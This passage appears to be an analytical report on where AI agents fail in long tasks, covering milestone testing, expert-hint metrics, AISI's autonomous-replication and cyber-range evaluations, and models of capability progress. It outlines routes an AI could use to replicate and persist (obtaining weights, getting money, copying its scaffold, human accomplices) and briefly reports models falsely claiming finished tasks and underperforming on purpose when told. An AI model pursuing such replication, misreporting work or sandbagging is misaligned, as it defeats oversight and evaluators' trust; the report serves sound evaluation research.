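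The median fatal error came at action seven, which is earlier than we would expect if the risk were the same at every action. The runs that Zhao and colleagues annotated, including successful ones, averaged about 35 actions, and about two thirds of them failed. A constant risk per action that produced this failure rate in runs of that length would put the median fatal error at about action 13. This estimate is rough because real runs vary in length. A mix of easier and harder tasks could also explain the difference, since the agent would go wrong sooner on the harder ones.

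Other studies give a similar but less tidy picture. In the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, 71 of the original errors came in the first three of seven numbered phases. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) found that failures in two hand-built systems were heavily concentrated in the early actions, where a central program plans the work and assigns it. In a third system, which assembles a new team of agents for each task, failures could arise at many points. Where a run goes wrong therefore depends on the scaffold as well as the task. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) found that the first errors in research agents' failed runs cluster at the beginning and the end. It also found errors in 36.9% of the successful runs, so a mistake often doesn't make a run fail.

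In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) had human annotators mark the first mistake in 2,518 agent runs on software, terminal and science tasks. Agents completed the task in only 30.5% of the runs that contained a mistake. One wrong action made the next 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong, so many of the errors late in a run resulted from an earlier one. Counting errors by position would therefore make the later steps of a task look harder than they are. The first-mistake analysis excludes "diffuse" failures, in which a run fails with no single decisive mistake, so it omits some of the runs that would best support the view that risk is spread across many steps.

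### Restarting an agent from the middle of its own run

All of these labels depend on someone judging a record in hindsight, whereas Shen and colleagues measured where runs failed. They took a failed run, rebuilt the software environment exactly as it stood after a given action, gave the agent its own record up to that point, and let it continue with its remaining budget. They repeated this at least eight times from each of many points to estimate the agent's chance of success from each one. The chance starts at the agent's usual success rate for the task and ends at zero, and the place where it drops is where the agent lost the task. Analysing one run took 331 restarts on average.

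They then asked four AI models to mark the first mistake in each run, using the instructions from Rahman and colleagues' study. The agent's chance of success did not drop at 64 of the 95 marked actions tested. Only 7 of 188 answers named the action with the largest drop, but this is weaker evidence against the labels, because simulations suggest that the method used to find that action identifies it exactly only 28% of the time. A human annotator did somewhat better, but the chance of success still did not drop at five of the ten marked actions tested. Labels of this kind are therefore a poor guide to exactly where a run fails.

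The restarts confirm that runs tend to go wrong early. The largest drop in the chance of success typically came 28% of the way through a run, and in 35 of the 47 failed runs it came no later than the agent's first change to the code. The action at that point was usually unremarkable. In one run, the chance of success fell from 9 in 32 to 0 in 32 at action 6, when the agent searched the code and turned to the wrong part. The agent had misread the problem, and its later errors followed from that.

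Shen and colleagues call a failure a *cliff* if a single drop in the agent's prospects accounts for at least half of the total loss, and *erosion* otherwise. They found 17 cliffs and 30 erosions for the main agent, and 20 cliffs and 40 erosions for the weaker one. About two thirds of the failures thus took place gradually, over several actions. Part of that loss reflects the shrinking action budget, because 31% of the main agent's restarted runs ended when it ran out of actions. Repeating the restarts with a full budget left the classification unchanged in 8 of 10 runs.

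This is the best evidence so far on how agents fail at tasks they can sometimes do, and it mostly suggests that the risk is spread out. But all 47 runs came from tasks the agent passed two to six times out of eight, which leaves out the tasks most likely to contain a gating step. On the 28 tasks it never passed, its chance of success was near zero at the first action, so there was no drop to find. Also, after a cliff in one run, the next run of the same task may go wrong elsewhere or succeed. To find a gating step with this method, researchers would have to take a task the agent never finishes, start the agent after a suspected hard step with that step already done correctly, and see whether it then succeeds.

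### Key tokens

One paper claims to know already that errors are concentrated. Arbuzov, Shvets and Bei (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that language models' errors gather at "key tokens", which make up 5–10% of a text and mark its important decisions. They replace the equal-risk formula with one that has two error rates:

P ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n − k)

Here n is the number of tokens, k is the number of key tokens (not the Weibull parameter), and e_key and e_non are the error rates on key and other tokens. If every token has a 1% error rate, the chance that a 1,000-token text is flawless is about 0.004%. If only 90 of the tokens carry that risk and the rest carry none, the chance is about 40%.

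The formula is sound, since it is the product rule with two kinds of step. But the paper synthesizes other people's work and does not measure where errors occur. Its main figure comes from a study by Fang and colleagues, who found that about 9% of tokens become easier to predict when the model can see distant text. That measures dependence on context, and a token can depend on distant text without being a place where models go wrong. Arbuzov and colleagues' optimistic forecast for long outputs also depends on their assumption that the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the length of the text. Even if they are right about text, the result may not carry over to agents, because a token is far smaller than a step of a task and an agent can correct a wrong word or a failed command later.

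### Long tasks made of nearly identical steps

Puzzles with a known solution allow experimenters to measure the error rate at each step directly. MAKER, the system in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, corrected errors by voting. It asked a model for the next move repeatedly until one answer was three votes ahead of any other. If the model is right with probability p and all its wrong answers agree, the correct move wins a vote with a lead of m with probability

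1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^m)

At p = 99.9% and a lead of three, the chance of an error is about one in a billion per move, which is low enough for a million moves. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

Voting helps only when the right answer is the most likely one. Under the same assumption about wrong answers, it lowers the success rate of any step that an agent gets right less than half the time. Requiring a lead of three votes raises Agent A's success rate per step from 90% to 99.9% and its completion rate from 12% to 97%. It lowers Agent B's success rate on the hard step from 13.4% to 0.4%, which lowers its completion rate. A checker who can recognise a correct answer would help both agents, even when most answers are wrong.

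The million-step experiment used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle that suited voting because its moves were nearly equally easy. Even so, one move took 18 rounds of sampling, and MAKER had to discard overlong and badly formatted answers, which tended to repeat the same mistakes. MAKER's developers warn that one step with an abnormally high error rate can make a long task fail.

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found such steps in Checkers Jumping, a similar puzzle in which a player swaps two rows of coloured pieces along a line of squares. As in MAKER, they gave the model the winning strategy, asked for one move at a time, and barred outside tools. On the Towers of Hanoi, OpenAI's o4-mini had an error rate of 8% or less on every move, with up to 12 disks. On Checkers Jumping, it made almost no errors on most moves but failed more than half the time on a few. With 11 pieces a side, voting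 let it finish 76% of its attempts. With 12 it finished 16%, and with 13, none. The model kept voting for the same wrong move, so more votes did not help.

This is the clearest published case of gating steps in a long task. The model usually chose the right move and then miscopied the board, for example by dropping one red piece from a long row of identical ones. Different models also failed on largely different moves, so a person studying the puzzle could hardly have guessed which moves would stop which model.

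Whether a model got a hard move right also depended on where it started. In a larger puzzle, GPT-5.2 got its hardest move right half of the time when it started at that move, and every time when it started two moves earlier and worked forward. Pushkin and Abbé used this to design a system that predicts eight moves ahead from several starting points and combines the predictions. With it, o4-mini finished 76% of the 13-piece puzzles, while the same model with plain voting had finished none.

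## Can the blocking step be identified before it falls?

Pushkin and Abbé could find the hard moves in Checkers Jumping because they knew the correct board after every move and could start a model anywhere in the puzzle. Real tasks rarely come with such an answer key, so evaluators who want to know which step stops an agent have to write one, ask an expert to recognise progress, or test one by one the skills the task seems to need. Each method has revealed steps that agents could not do. It is much harder to tell whether an agent needs such a step to finish the task, and how soon it will manage it.

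### Starting the agent at each step

In 2024, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a way to estimate the chance that an agent completes a dangerous task it almost never finishes. Evaluators divide the task into ordered milestones. They start the agent at each milestone as if it had already passed the earlier ones, run it several times, and record how often it reaches the next. They multiply these rates to get the estimate for the whole task. The step with the lowest rate is a possible blocking step.

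Testing each step separately gives more information for the same computing power. Suppose a task has two steps and an agent passes each 5% of the time, so it finishes one run in 400. A hundred attempts at the whole task would have a 78% chance of producing no success, and about 95 of them would end at the first step. Evaluators could instead run the first step 100 times, then run the second step 100 times from a successful finish of the first. In simulations of this example, this made the variance of the estimate 9.5 times lower, which cuts the typical error to about a third. Adding milestones helps further, but eight do nearly as well as sixteen.

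Researchers tested the method that year on ten tasks involving typing commands, running Python code, and solving logic and mathematics problems. The agents used GPT-4o or the older GPT-3.5, both long since surpassed. The researchers ran each milestone and each whole task 100 times. They first counted a run as a success only if the agent passed every milestone in the planned order. Under that rule, the milestone estimates closely matched the true completion rates on nine of the ten tasks.

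In the exception, the agent had to edit a small program, run it, and edit it again based on the output. It passed the first milestone in 7 runs out of 100, and its work in those seven was poor. The estimated success rate for the whole task was 0.1% when the second milestone started from that work, and 4.3% when it started from a solution written by a person. The true rate was 1%. A step's success rate therefore depends on the state in which the agent starts it, and a clean starting point can hide a blocking step that the agent's own poor work would create.

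The team then scored the same tasks by the final answer alone, which is usually all that matters. By this measure, the true success rate was above the milestone estimate's 97.5% interval on seven of the ten tasks. On a treasure hunt through a series of folders, the estimate was 39%, but agents reached the right final answer 79% of the time.

Agents were reaching the answer in ways the milestones did not cover. One subtask had 12 possible answers, so an agent that had failed the earlier steps could still guess correctly one time in 12. In a question about how long a marathon runner would take to reach the Moon, the designers expected a calculation in kilometres per hour, but the model worked in marathons per hour. Agents can also do steps in a different order, or do one without reporting it in the form the grader expects. An agent with a success rate near zero on a milestone may therefore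 still finish the task by another route.

The milestone method works best when a task's steps have only one sensible order, such as downloading wallet software, creating a wallet, and generating an address, but few interesting tasks are like that. The team reviewed METR's public tasks and judged that most could not be neatly divided. A list of bugs has no natural order, and a developer can build a website for hexagonal chess with many different tools. The team expected milestones to become less useful as tasks grew more complex.

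### What a row of failures proves

In a milestone test, agents typically fail every attempt at a gating step. But ten failures in ten attempts are still consistent with a success rate of around 30%, and at that rate an agent that can keep retrying could get through the step quite soon.

Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, work out what such a record implies about an agent that can make many attempts. The answer depends on how much progress the agent loses when it fails. For example, an agent might pass each of four steps 10% of the time and have 40 attempts, each at a single step. Its chance of finishing is 58% if it keeps its progress after a failure, but about 0.3% if every failure sends it back to the beginning.

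The same test results can therefore support very different conclusions. Suppose an agent fails all ten tests at each of four milestones, and evaluators want to be 97.5% confident that its chance of finishing is at most 1%. They can be that confident for up to 169 attempts if each failure erases all progress, but for only 10 attempts if the agent keeps its progress.

Their bound also shows how hard it is to rest the case on one step. For an agent that keeps its progress, the chance of finishing a task of k steps within B attempts is at most

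(B − k + 1) × p

where p is its success rate on any one of the steps. With four steps and 50 attempts, p must be below one in 4,700 to keep the chance of finishing under 1%. Showing that at the same confidence would take more than 17,000 failures without a success. If the agent fails at all four steps, 64 failures on each are enough.

Gated tasks take the most runs to test. By definition the agent passes the other steps easily, so all the evidence of failure has to come from the gating step, and nobody runs an agent 17,000 times on one hard step of a long task. In practice, evaluators can say that an agent rarely passes a step, but they can't show by testing alone that it is unable to pass it.

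These guarantees also depend on conditions that the tests do not check. The agent must be unable to skip a step or take another route, and its success rate on a step in real use must never exceed the rate measured from the prepared start, whatever has happened before. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give an example of how the last condition can fail. Suppose an agent has the right idea for the whole task in 10% of runs. If evaluators test each of two steps in fresh runs, they measure 10% for both and multiply to get 1%. But an agent with the right idea passes both steps, so it finishes the task 10% of the time.

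### Counting an expert's hints

For milestones that the agent never passed, Phuong and colleagues suggested measuring how much help it needs. Each time the agent is about to act, evaluators draw a number of possible next actions from the model, remove duplicates, and rank them by the probability the model gives them. A human expert goes down the list and picks the first action that seems likely to make progress. If that is the i-th on the list, the help costs

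log₂(i(i + 1)) bits

Choosing the first action on the list counts as 1 bit of help, the second as 2.6 bits, and the tenth as 6.8 bits. The formula assigns a probability of 1/(i(i + 1)) to the model choosing the i-th action unaided, and these probabilities add up to one over an endless list. Multiplying the probabilities of the actions taken in a run gives an estimate of the chance that the agent would have succeeded unaided, which is 2^(−b) for a run that needed b bits of help.

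The bits help locate a hard step, because the expert has to go far down the agent's list of choices there. The total is much less useful for estimating the agent's success rate. Each action adds one bit to the total even when the agent's first choice is right, so an agent that takes 20 trivial actions without any help gets an estimated success rate of about one in a million.

The team that tested the milestones turned this into a general objection. Adding trivial steps, such as printing "hello world", to an easy task raises its total number of bits but hardly changes the agent's chance of finishing. With enough of these steps, the total matches that of a hard task, although the agent still finishes the easy task often and the hard one rarely. No formula can therefore convert bits into success rates. A different way of calculating the total might soften the problem, but the team did not expect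 one to remove it.

The team instead proposed the *Expert Completion Ratio*. The evaluators keep duplicate samples, and the expert counts how many of the sampled actions would make progress, then continues from the best one. If 3 of 10 would make progress, the success rate for that action is about 30%. Multiplying the rates for all the actions gives the estimated success rate for the task. A trivial action scores 10 out of 10 and has almost no effect on the estimate.

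The table shows four of the ten tasks. The first column of figures is the true rate when the agent had to pass every milestone in order, and the last is the true rate when only the final answer counted.

| Task | Every milestone passed in order | Milestone estimate | Estimate from bits | Expert Completion Ratio | Right final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double a number repeatedly | 96% | 95% | 0.4% | 98% | 96% |
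| Find a volume of refrigerant gas | 58% | 56% | 0.2% | 24% | 91% |
| Follow puzzles through folders | 46% | 39% | 0.4% | 37% | 79% |
| Edit, run and re-edit a program | 1% | 0.1% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 3% |

Measured in bits, the doubling task looked harder than the program task, even though the agent nearly always finished the first and almost never finished the second. The ratio was within ten percentage points of the strict completion rate on eight of the ten tasks, but it was far too low for the refrigerant task. Each expert figure is an average over only three runs.

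The ratio has weaknesses that matter more for newer agents. It assumes that a rejected action can never lead to success, but agents increasingly recover from mistakes. It also assumes that the agent would do as well after any acceptable action as after the best one. The expert can only reward progress they recognise, so an odd but workable route counts as a failure. The labour also grows with the length of the run. With ten candidates per action, the expert would have to read 3,000 candidates for a run of 300 actions.

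### Testing the component skills

Evaluators can also test the skills a task would require instead of the whole task. AISI's *RepliBench* did this in 2025 for autonomous replication, in which an AI system copies itself onto other computers and spreads without human help. AISI used a version of fault tree analysis, which engineers use to trace a system's failure to the component faults that could cause it. AISI identified four necessary capabilities: obtaining the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), running copies on new machines, getting money or computing power, and keeping access to the machines. It divided these into 20 families of tasks, which agents attempted in a sealed test environment with simulated outside services.

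The best of seven models scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on 9 of them in their hardest versions. Each score is the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds, so if attempts were independent, a model could reach 50% with a success rate of only 6.7% per attempt. That standard is sensible for a danger that needs to happen only once, but a component on which a model scores above 50% could still be the step that stops an agent with only one attempt.

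AISI judged that a few key tasks were holding the models back. The models struggled to set up copies that would keep running and to get past more realistic protections around model weights, and all of them failed the test on the identity checks that financial companies require. This is one of the few published cases in which evaluators listed the likely blocking steps of a long task while those steps still blocked it.

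AISI also expected later models to do substantially better on one of them, the identity test, because it depended on making convincing images and image generators had improved after the tests. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the best model's success rate on 11 of the 20 evaluations rose from under 5% in early 2023 to over 60% by summer 2025. The five strongest models of the third quarter of 2025 did best at getting money and computing power, a group of tasks that includes the identity check. They were still weak at copying themselves onto machines and staying there, as the strongest models had been a few months before.

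That pattern fits the prediction, but a group's average can rise while one of its tasks stays at zero. The rise from 5% to 60% also can't show whether the remaining obstacles had moved.

Some of the failures in RepliBench probably weren't caused by a lack of skill. Some models claimed to have finished tasks they had not started, some noticed that the environment was simulated and refused to continue, and others skipped parts that seemed ethically dubious. The score alone doesn't show whether a model refused a step or was unable to do it. The distinction matters for forecasting because a different prompt or a little more training might remove a refusal at once. AISI has also confirmed that models can underperform on purpose when told to, although it has not found one doing so unprompted.

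AISI infers from the component tests that a model that can't do all of these tasks probably can't replicate autonomously, though one that can do them all might still fail to combine them. The first claim holds only if the listed steps are unavoidable, which AISI recognises by making the claim conditional on its threat model.

In 2024, METR looked for barriers that might stop rogue AI agents from multiplying on a large scale and found none that were decisive. This is consistent with RepliBench, which measured the models of its day, because METR was considering what more capable agents might do. But it weakens the case for treating any single failed component as a lasting obstacle. An identity check stops an agent only if every source of money requires one and nobody helps the agent, and AISI's own conclusion makes an exception for human accomplices. An agent needs the model's weights only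 if it has to run the model itself. It might instead copy just its scaffold and keep using the model through the developer's service.

Component tests can therefore identify a gating step only if evaluators first survey the alternative routes. That survey requires judgement about the world outside the test, and a long list of routes is hard to complete. An evaluator who misses a route will call a step necessary when it isn't. The error is large under the formula for workarounds, because an easy untested route counts for more than a hard tested one.

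### Failures between the steps

An agent may also pass every component test and still fail the task. In a small example from the Frontier AI Trends Report, models could search online databases and find the DNA sequences needed for a plasmid, a ring of DNA used in genetic engineering, but they failed to design the whole plasmid, for instance because they joined the sequences in the wrong order.

Irregular, a company that evaluates what AI models can do in cyber attacks, tests for failures of this kind with *CyScenarioBench*. It builds simulated networks modelled on real incidents and maps each as a tree of steps, with the conditions each step requires. It distinguishes single tasks, paths of several steps, and whole campaigns, in which the model must choose between branches and cope with obstacles. Irregular reports that models commonly do well on single tasks, such as analysing a network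 or writing code, but fail when they have to put tasks in order, follow a branching plan, or repair their own errors. For example, a model may pursue a dead end or act on an outdated picture of the network.

Irregular concludes that tests of single tasks underestimate the risk. For an agent working alone, its evidence seems to suggest that they overestimate it, since a model that can't combine its skills is less dangerous than its scores on the separate tasks imply. The conclusion makes more sense for a model that advises a person, because the person may be able to combine the skills.

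Evaluators can check for such failures with the product rule. Suppose an agent passes every step of a task in ten out of ten tests, each from a clean start. If its true chance of passing all the steps in sequence were 50%, it would get this perfect record only about once in a thousand times, however many steps there are. So if it still finishes half of its runs or fewer, the failures must come from something other than the steps as tested. The agent may be passing bad work from one step to the next, as the coding agents did with their own earlier changes, or the task may contain a step that nobody listed.

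Irregular's later results come close to this comparison. *Assessing GPT-5.5 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.5 solved all of Irregular's "atomic" challenges, which each test a single skill. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that OpenAI's next model was slightly stronger overall but solved only 7 of the 11 multi-stage scenarios. The atomic challenges are not the steps of those scenarios, though, so a scenario could include a step harder than any of them. Only testing each scenario's own steps separately would show how much of the shortfall comes from joining them.

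Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that by September 2026, GPT-6 Astra averaged 59% on the scenarios, against 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It succeeded at least once on 9 of the 10, including one that had previously gone unsolved. None of those nine therefore contains a step that it can never pass, but the tenth may still contain a blocking step.

If agents fail mainly at joining steps together, testing each step separately won't locate the problem, because that weakness can stop an agent at a different place in every run.

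### The control system that wasn't the obstacle

A task's name can suggest the wrong blocking step. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported results for two simulated networks that a model had to attack from the inside. Anthropic's Mythos Preview finished "The Last Ones", set in a corporate network, in some attempts. It never finished "Cooling Tower", which is about operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment in places such as factories and power plants.

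The model got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the exercise, although an observer would naturally guess from these two results that the industrial equipment had stopped it. AISI warned that the result did not necessarily mean the model was weak at attacking industrial systems. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also failed on the IT steps, which come before the control system in an exercise of only seven steps.

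In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, the first completions by any model. The newer version must therefore have been able to do the industrial steps as well as the IT steps. The earlier version got stuck before reaching the industrial steps, so its failures don't show whether it could have done them.

Someone who blamed the industrial equipment in April would have watched for progress in the wrong skill and expected no model to finish until that skill improved. Knowing where the runs stopped would have identified the right skill, but not whether the control system would be the next obstacle. Starting the model after the IT steps, as in a milestone test, would answer that question. AISI had done something similar on another of its networks, testing models separately on each of the first three goals. The models increasingly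 achieved the easiest of the three but seldom the other two.

The number of runs is small, so the improvement between April and May may be less abrupt than it looks. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 7% to 65%, and an agent with a 20% chance of finishing would still fail ten times in a row about one time in nine. Where a run stops can also depend on how much computing the agent may use. AISI capped each run at 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview's performance was still improving with more tokens at that cap.

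### How near, and what lies behind

Finding the step where runs stop is easier than estimating how close an agent is to passing it, because a measured success rate near zero gives almost no information about that distance. Ruling out a success rate of 1% at 95% confidence takes about 300 failures in a row. If success on the step follows the logistic curve with steepness a, an agent at 1% needs a capability gain of 4.6/a to reach a 50% success rate, and an agent at 0.1% needs 6.9/a. In ten attempts, both agents will nearly always have no successes. Even an exact success rate would not be enough for a forecast without a, which evaluators can estimate only after several models have started to pass the step.

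An agent may also be closer to clearing the blocking step than its score suggests, because evaluators used a poor scaffold (the software around the model). AISI spent two weeks improving the scaffold for one leading model and raised the model's success rate on a set of hacking tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. The best scaffold needed only about 13% of the tokens that an unimproved one used to reach a 25% success rate. A better scaffold may therefore get a model past a step that looks like a limit of the model, with no new training.

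Better evidence of how close an agent is to passing a step sometimes comes from outside the test. AISI could predict progress on identity checks because it knew what the step depended on and could see that image generators were improving quickly. It could not have learned this from the zeros in its own results. The same reasoning applies to any step with a known cause, such as a missing tool or permission, and an evaluator may even know when the agent will get it. It does not help when nobody knows why the agent fails, as with Newman's sense that something is missing.

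Ordinary runs reveal little about the steps after the blocking one. If an agent passes a gating step 1% of the time, on average only one run in 100 will reach the next step. Suppose a task has 18 steps that the agent passes 99.5% of the time and two consecutive steps that it passes 5% of the time. The agent finishes about 0.2% of its runs. If it mastered the first hard step, an observer unaware of the second would expect it to finish about 90% of runs, but it would finish less than 5%.

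Evaluators can expose the later step by starting the agent from a prepared point, provided they think to test that step and can build a realistic starting state. The result may still be uncertain. In the program-editing task, estimates differed by a factor of about 40 depending on whether the agent started from a person's solution or its own work. A later step may look easy from a clean start and still stop an agent that barely completed the previous one.

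## Do hard steps fall one at a time, together or suddenly?

An agent that can complete one hard step may still fail at the next. How long it keeps failing depends on how much harder the next step is and on whether progress on one step brings progress on the other.

### If one general ability drives every step

Suppose an agent has a single ability x that grows over time, and it passes a step once x exceeds the step's difficulty. The agent then passes steps in order of difficulty, and a stronger agent can do everything a weaker one can. Only the hardest step is left while x is between the two highest difficulties, so the wait for that step depends on the gap between them.

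Order statistics, the mathematics of ranked samples, gives the size of that gap. If the n difficulties are random draws from a distribution F, the chance that exactly one of them exceeds x is nF(x)ⁿ⁻¹(1 − F(x)). Adding this up over all values of x gives the average gap:

E[gap] = n ∫ F(x)ⁿ⁻¹ (1 − F(x)) dx

The result depends on how often the distribution produces very hard steps. The table gives the average gap, measured in standard deviations of difficulty. In the heavy-tailed case, the chance that a step's difficulty exceeds d falls as 1/d³.

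| Steps in the task | Normal | Exponential | Heavy-tailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.13 | 1 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.54 | 1 | 1.14 |
| 32 | 0.42 | 1 | 1.66 |
| 100 | 0.36 | 1 | 2.42 |
| 1,000 | 0.29 | 1 | 5.21 |

If step difficulties follow a normal distribution, the average gap between the hardest step and the second hardest shrinks as a task gets longer, but very slowly. Going from 32 steps to 1,000 reduces it by only about a third. With an exponential distribution, which is memoryless, the average gap is one standard deviation however many steps there are. If the distribution has heavy tails, a longer task is more likely to contain one step far harder than all the others, and the gap grows without limit.

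If ability rises by one standard deviation a year, the last of 32 steps falls, on average, about five months after the second-to-last in the normal case, a year after it in the exponential case and 20 months after it in the heavy-tailed case.

These gaps also show how often a single step gates a task. Suppose the agent's odds of passing a step fall tenfold for each standard deviation of difficulty. At the average gap for 32 steps, its odds on the hardest step are 2.6 times worse than on the second hardest if difficulties are normally distributed, 10 times worse if they are exponential and about 46 times worse if they are heavy-tailed. A typical long task with normally distributed difficulties therefore has a cluster of hard steps that fall at about the same time. Some tasks still have a single gating step, since about 13% of 32-step tasks have a gap at least twice the average.

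### If each step needs its own skill

Steps might instead depend on skills that improve independently. The order in which they fall would then depend on when agents acquire each skill, and one agent may pass a step that a generally stronger agent fails.

Suppose every unsolved step has the same chance of being solved each month, and the average wait for any one step is six months. Half of 32 steps would be solved in about four months, but solving all of them would take about two years. The last step would still take six months on average after the others were solved. Someone who expected the second half to be solved as quickly as the first would be far too optimistic.

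Developers could shorten the last wait by concentrating on the remaining step, if they can tell what it is.

### How far skills rise together

*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, measures how closely different abilities move together. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of scores that account for most of the differences between models. The first component accounts for about half of the variance. It gives positive and fairly similar weights to tests of science, coding, mathematics and other skills, so it looks like general capability.

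A second component was much weaker and of borderline statistical significance. It rose with scores on agent tasks and fell with scores on vision and hard mathematics. Anthropic's Claude models scored highest on it, which is why the paper's title includes "Claudiness".

A strong first component has two possible explanations. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well models do on unrelated tasks. In the "contingent" world, abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them because customers want models that do everything. Epoch takes the second component as weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic focused on agentic coding and its models didn't become exceptional at advanced mathematics.

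If progress is contingent, a hard step falls when somebody does the work to solve it, and a step that no customer cares about could stay hard for years.

Correlations between benchmarks don't settle whether hard steps fall together either. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, with 0.79 within the same category and 0.68 across categories. But it warns that a wide range of model release dates raises these figures. Models released years apart will rank the same way on almost any test because newer models are generally better, much as height and vocabulary correlate among children of different ages.

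Other analysts disagree about how many abilities there are. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts one study that found a single general factor with another that found three: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. Different abilities also seem to improve for different reasons. According to *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, knowledge mostly depends on model size, while reasoning and modelling other minds improve in models that think more before answering. Steps that need knowledge could therefore fall at quite different times from steps that need reasoning.

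Even a strong common factor across benchmarks is weak evidence about single steps, because averaging removes most of what is specific to each task. If general ability explains only 20% of the differences between models on each task, and the rest is specific to that task, then general ability explains 96% of the differences in average scores over 100 such tasks. Benchmark scores could therefore move almost together while the steps inside them fall in no particular order.

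Results for individual groups of tasks are less consistent. Irregular tested two OpenAI models on finding flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 14% of the challenges labelled easy, 15% of the medium ones and 17% of the hard ones. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63%, 30% and 39%. Neither solved a challenge in the top "elite" category. If there were a single scale of difficulty and Irregular's labels followed it, both models would succeed less often at each step from easy to hard. The labels may be wrong for AI systems, but in that case task designers can't be relied on to rank a task's steps either.

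### Thirty-two steps through a simulated network

The best-documented long task divided into steps is AISI's "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines. Its 32 steps run in sequence from first reconnaissance to full control of the network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete them. The network has no active defenders, and models are not penalized for setting off alerts, so it is an easier target than most real networks.

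In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps. Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 and finished 3 of its 10 runs, making it the first model to finish any. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished 6 of 10 and GPT-5.5 had finished 3 of 10.

Mythos Preview averaged more steps than Opus 4.6 mostly because three of its ten runs in April finished. The ten runs covered about 220 steps in total, and the three finished runs account for 96 of them. The other seven averaged about 18 steps each, only slightly more than the older model did.

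Results from the summer allow the same calculation for Kimi K3, a model made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model, and their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it well below the newest leading models. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, it averaged 17 steps and finished one run in ten, so its other nine runs averaged about 15.

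The table compares these results with a version of the task in which every step is equally likely to fail and a run ends at its first failure. In that version, the average number of steps determines how many runs should finish.

| Model | Average steps out of 32 | Runs finished, out of 10 | Finishes expected with equal risk | Average steps in unfinished runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 | 2.2 | 16 |
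| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 | 2.5 | 15 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | 22 | 3 | 4.6 | 18 |

All three models finished less often than they would if every step were equally risky. Together they finished 4 of 30 runs instead of about 9, a shortfall that would happen by chance roughly 3% of the time. Results for the leading US models suggest the same pattern. The Decoder reports that they averaged 28.5 steps, which would mean eight finishes in ten if the risk were equal, but the strongest finished six or seven.

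Runs must therefore be less likely to fail at the early steps than at the later ones. A hard stretch somewhere in the middle, after which most runs finish, would explain both the shortfall and the similar averages of the unfinished runs.

The open-weight model GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, also stalled partway through the attack. AISI reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that it reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11. A weaker model can evidently complete the early steps of the attack about as well as a stronger one.

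### Other explanations for the stalls

An average of 18 doesn't show that seven runs stopped near step 18, since they could have stopped anywhere from step 5 to step 31. Difficulty might also rise gradually along the attack, with no single hard stretch, and that too would produce fewer finishes than if every step were equally risky. AISI cautions that it can't tell from its records of GLM-5.2 and other models whether a step was too hard or the model was weak at planning over a long period. An agent that slowly loses track of its plan will stall in the second half of any long task.

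Some runs may have run out of tokens, since the April version of Mythos Preview was still making progress at AISI's cap of 100 million. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) found that three of the five models they examined on The Last Ones, including Opus 4.6, were still improving at the cap. Opus 4.6 may therefore have never finished partly because of its token budget.

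Two models had levelled off. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest, seems to have reached the limit of its ability. The newer Mythos Preview levelled off at a high average, but some of its runs remained unfinished. Its average run gained less than a tenth of a step between 50 million and 100 million tokens, which met McFadyen and colleagues' standard for levelling off. More tokens alone would probably not have been enough to complete the unfinished runs, which may have been stopped by a hard step or by an early mistake.

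Some of the apparent jumps could be due to chance. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, a difference as large as three finishes against six would still occur 37% of the time. A difference as large as Opus 4.6's zero finishes against the newer version's six would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. Completion did rise quickly between February, when Anthropic released Opus 4.6, and May.

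But the success rate didn't rise all the way. Agent B, with its one bad step, would have gone from 12% to 90% once that step became as easy as the others. In July, the best models still failed three or four runs in ten on The Last Ones. If a single hard step held them back, they learned it gradually, with a success rate that passed through 30% and 60%.

### A harder network that fell at once

AISI's next published result was more abrupt. Its "Zero Energy" network has stronger security than The Last Ones and no planted route to control. AISI spent five months building it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, but GPT-6.2 Astra did so in five hours, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

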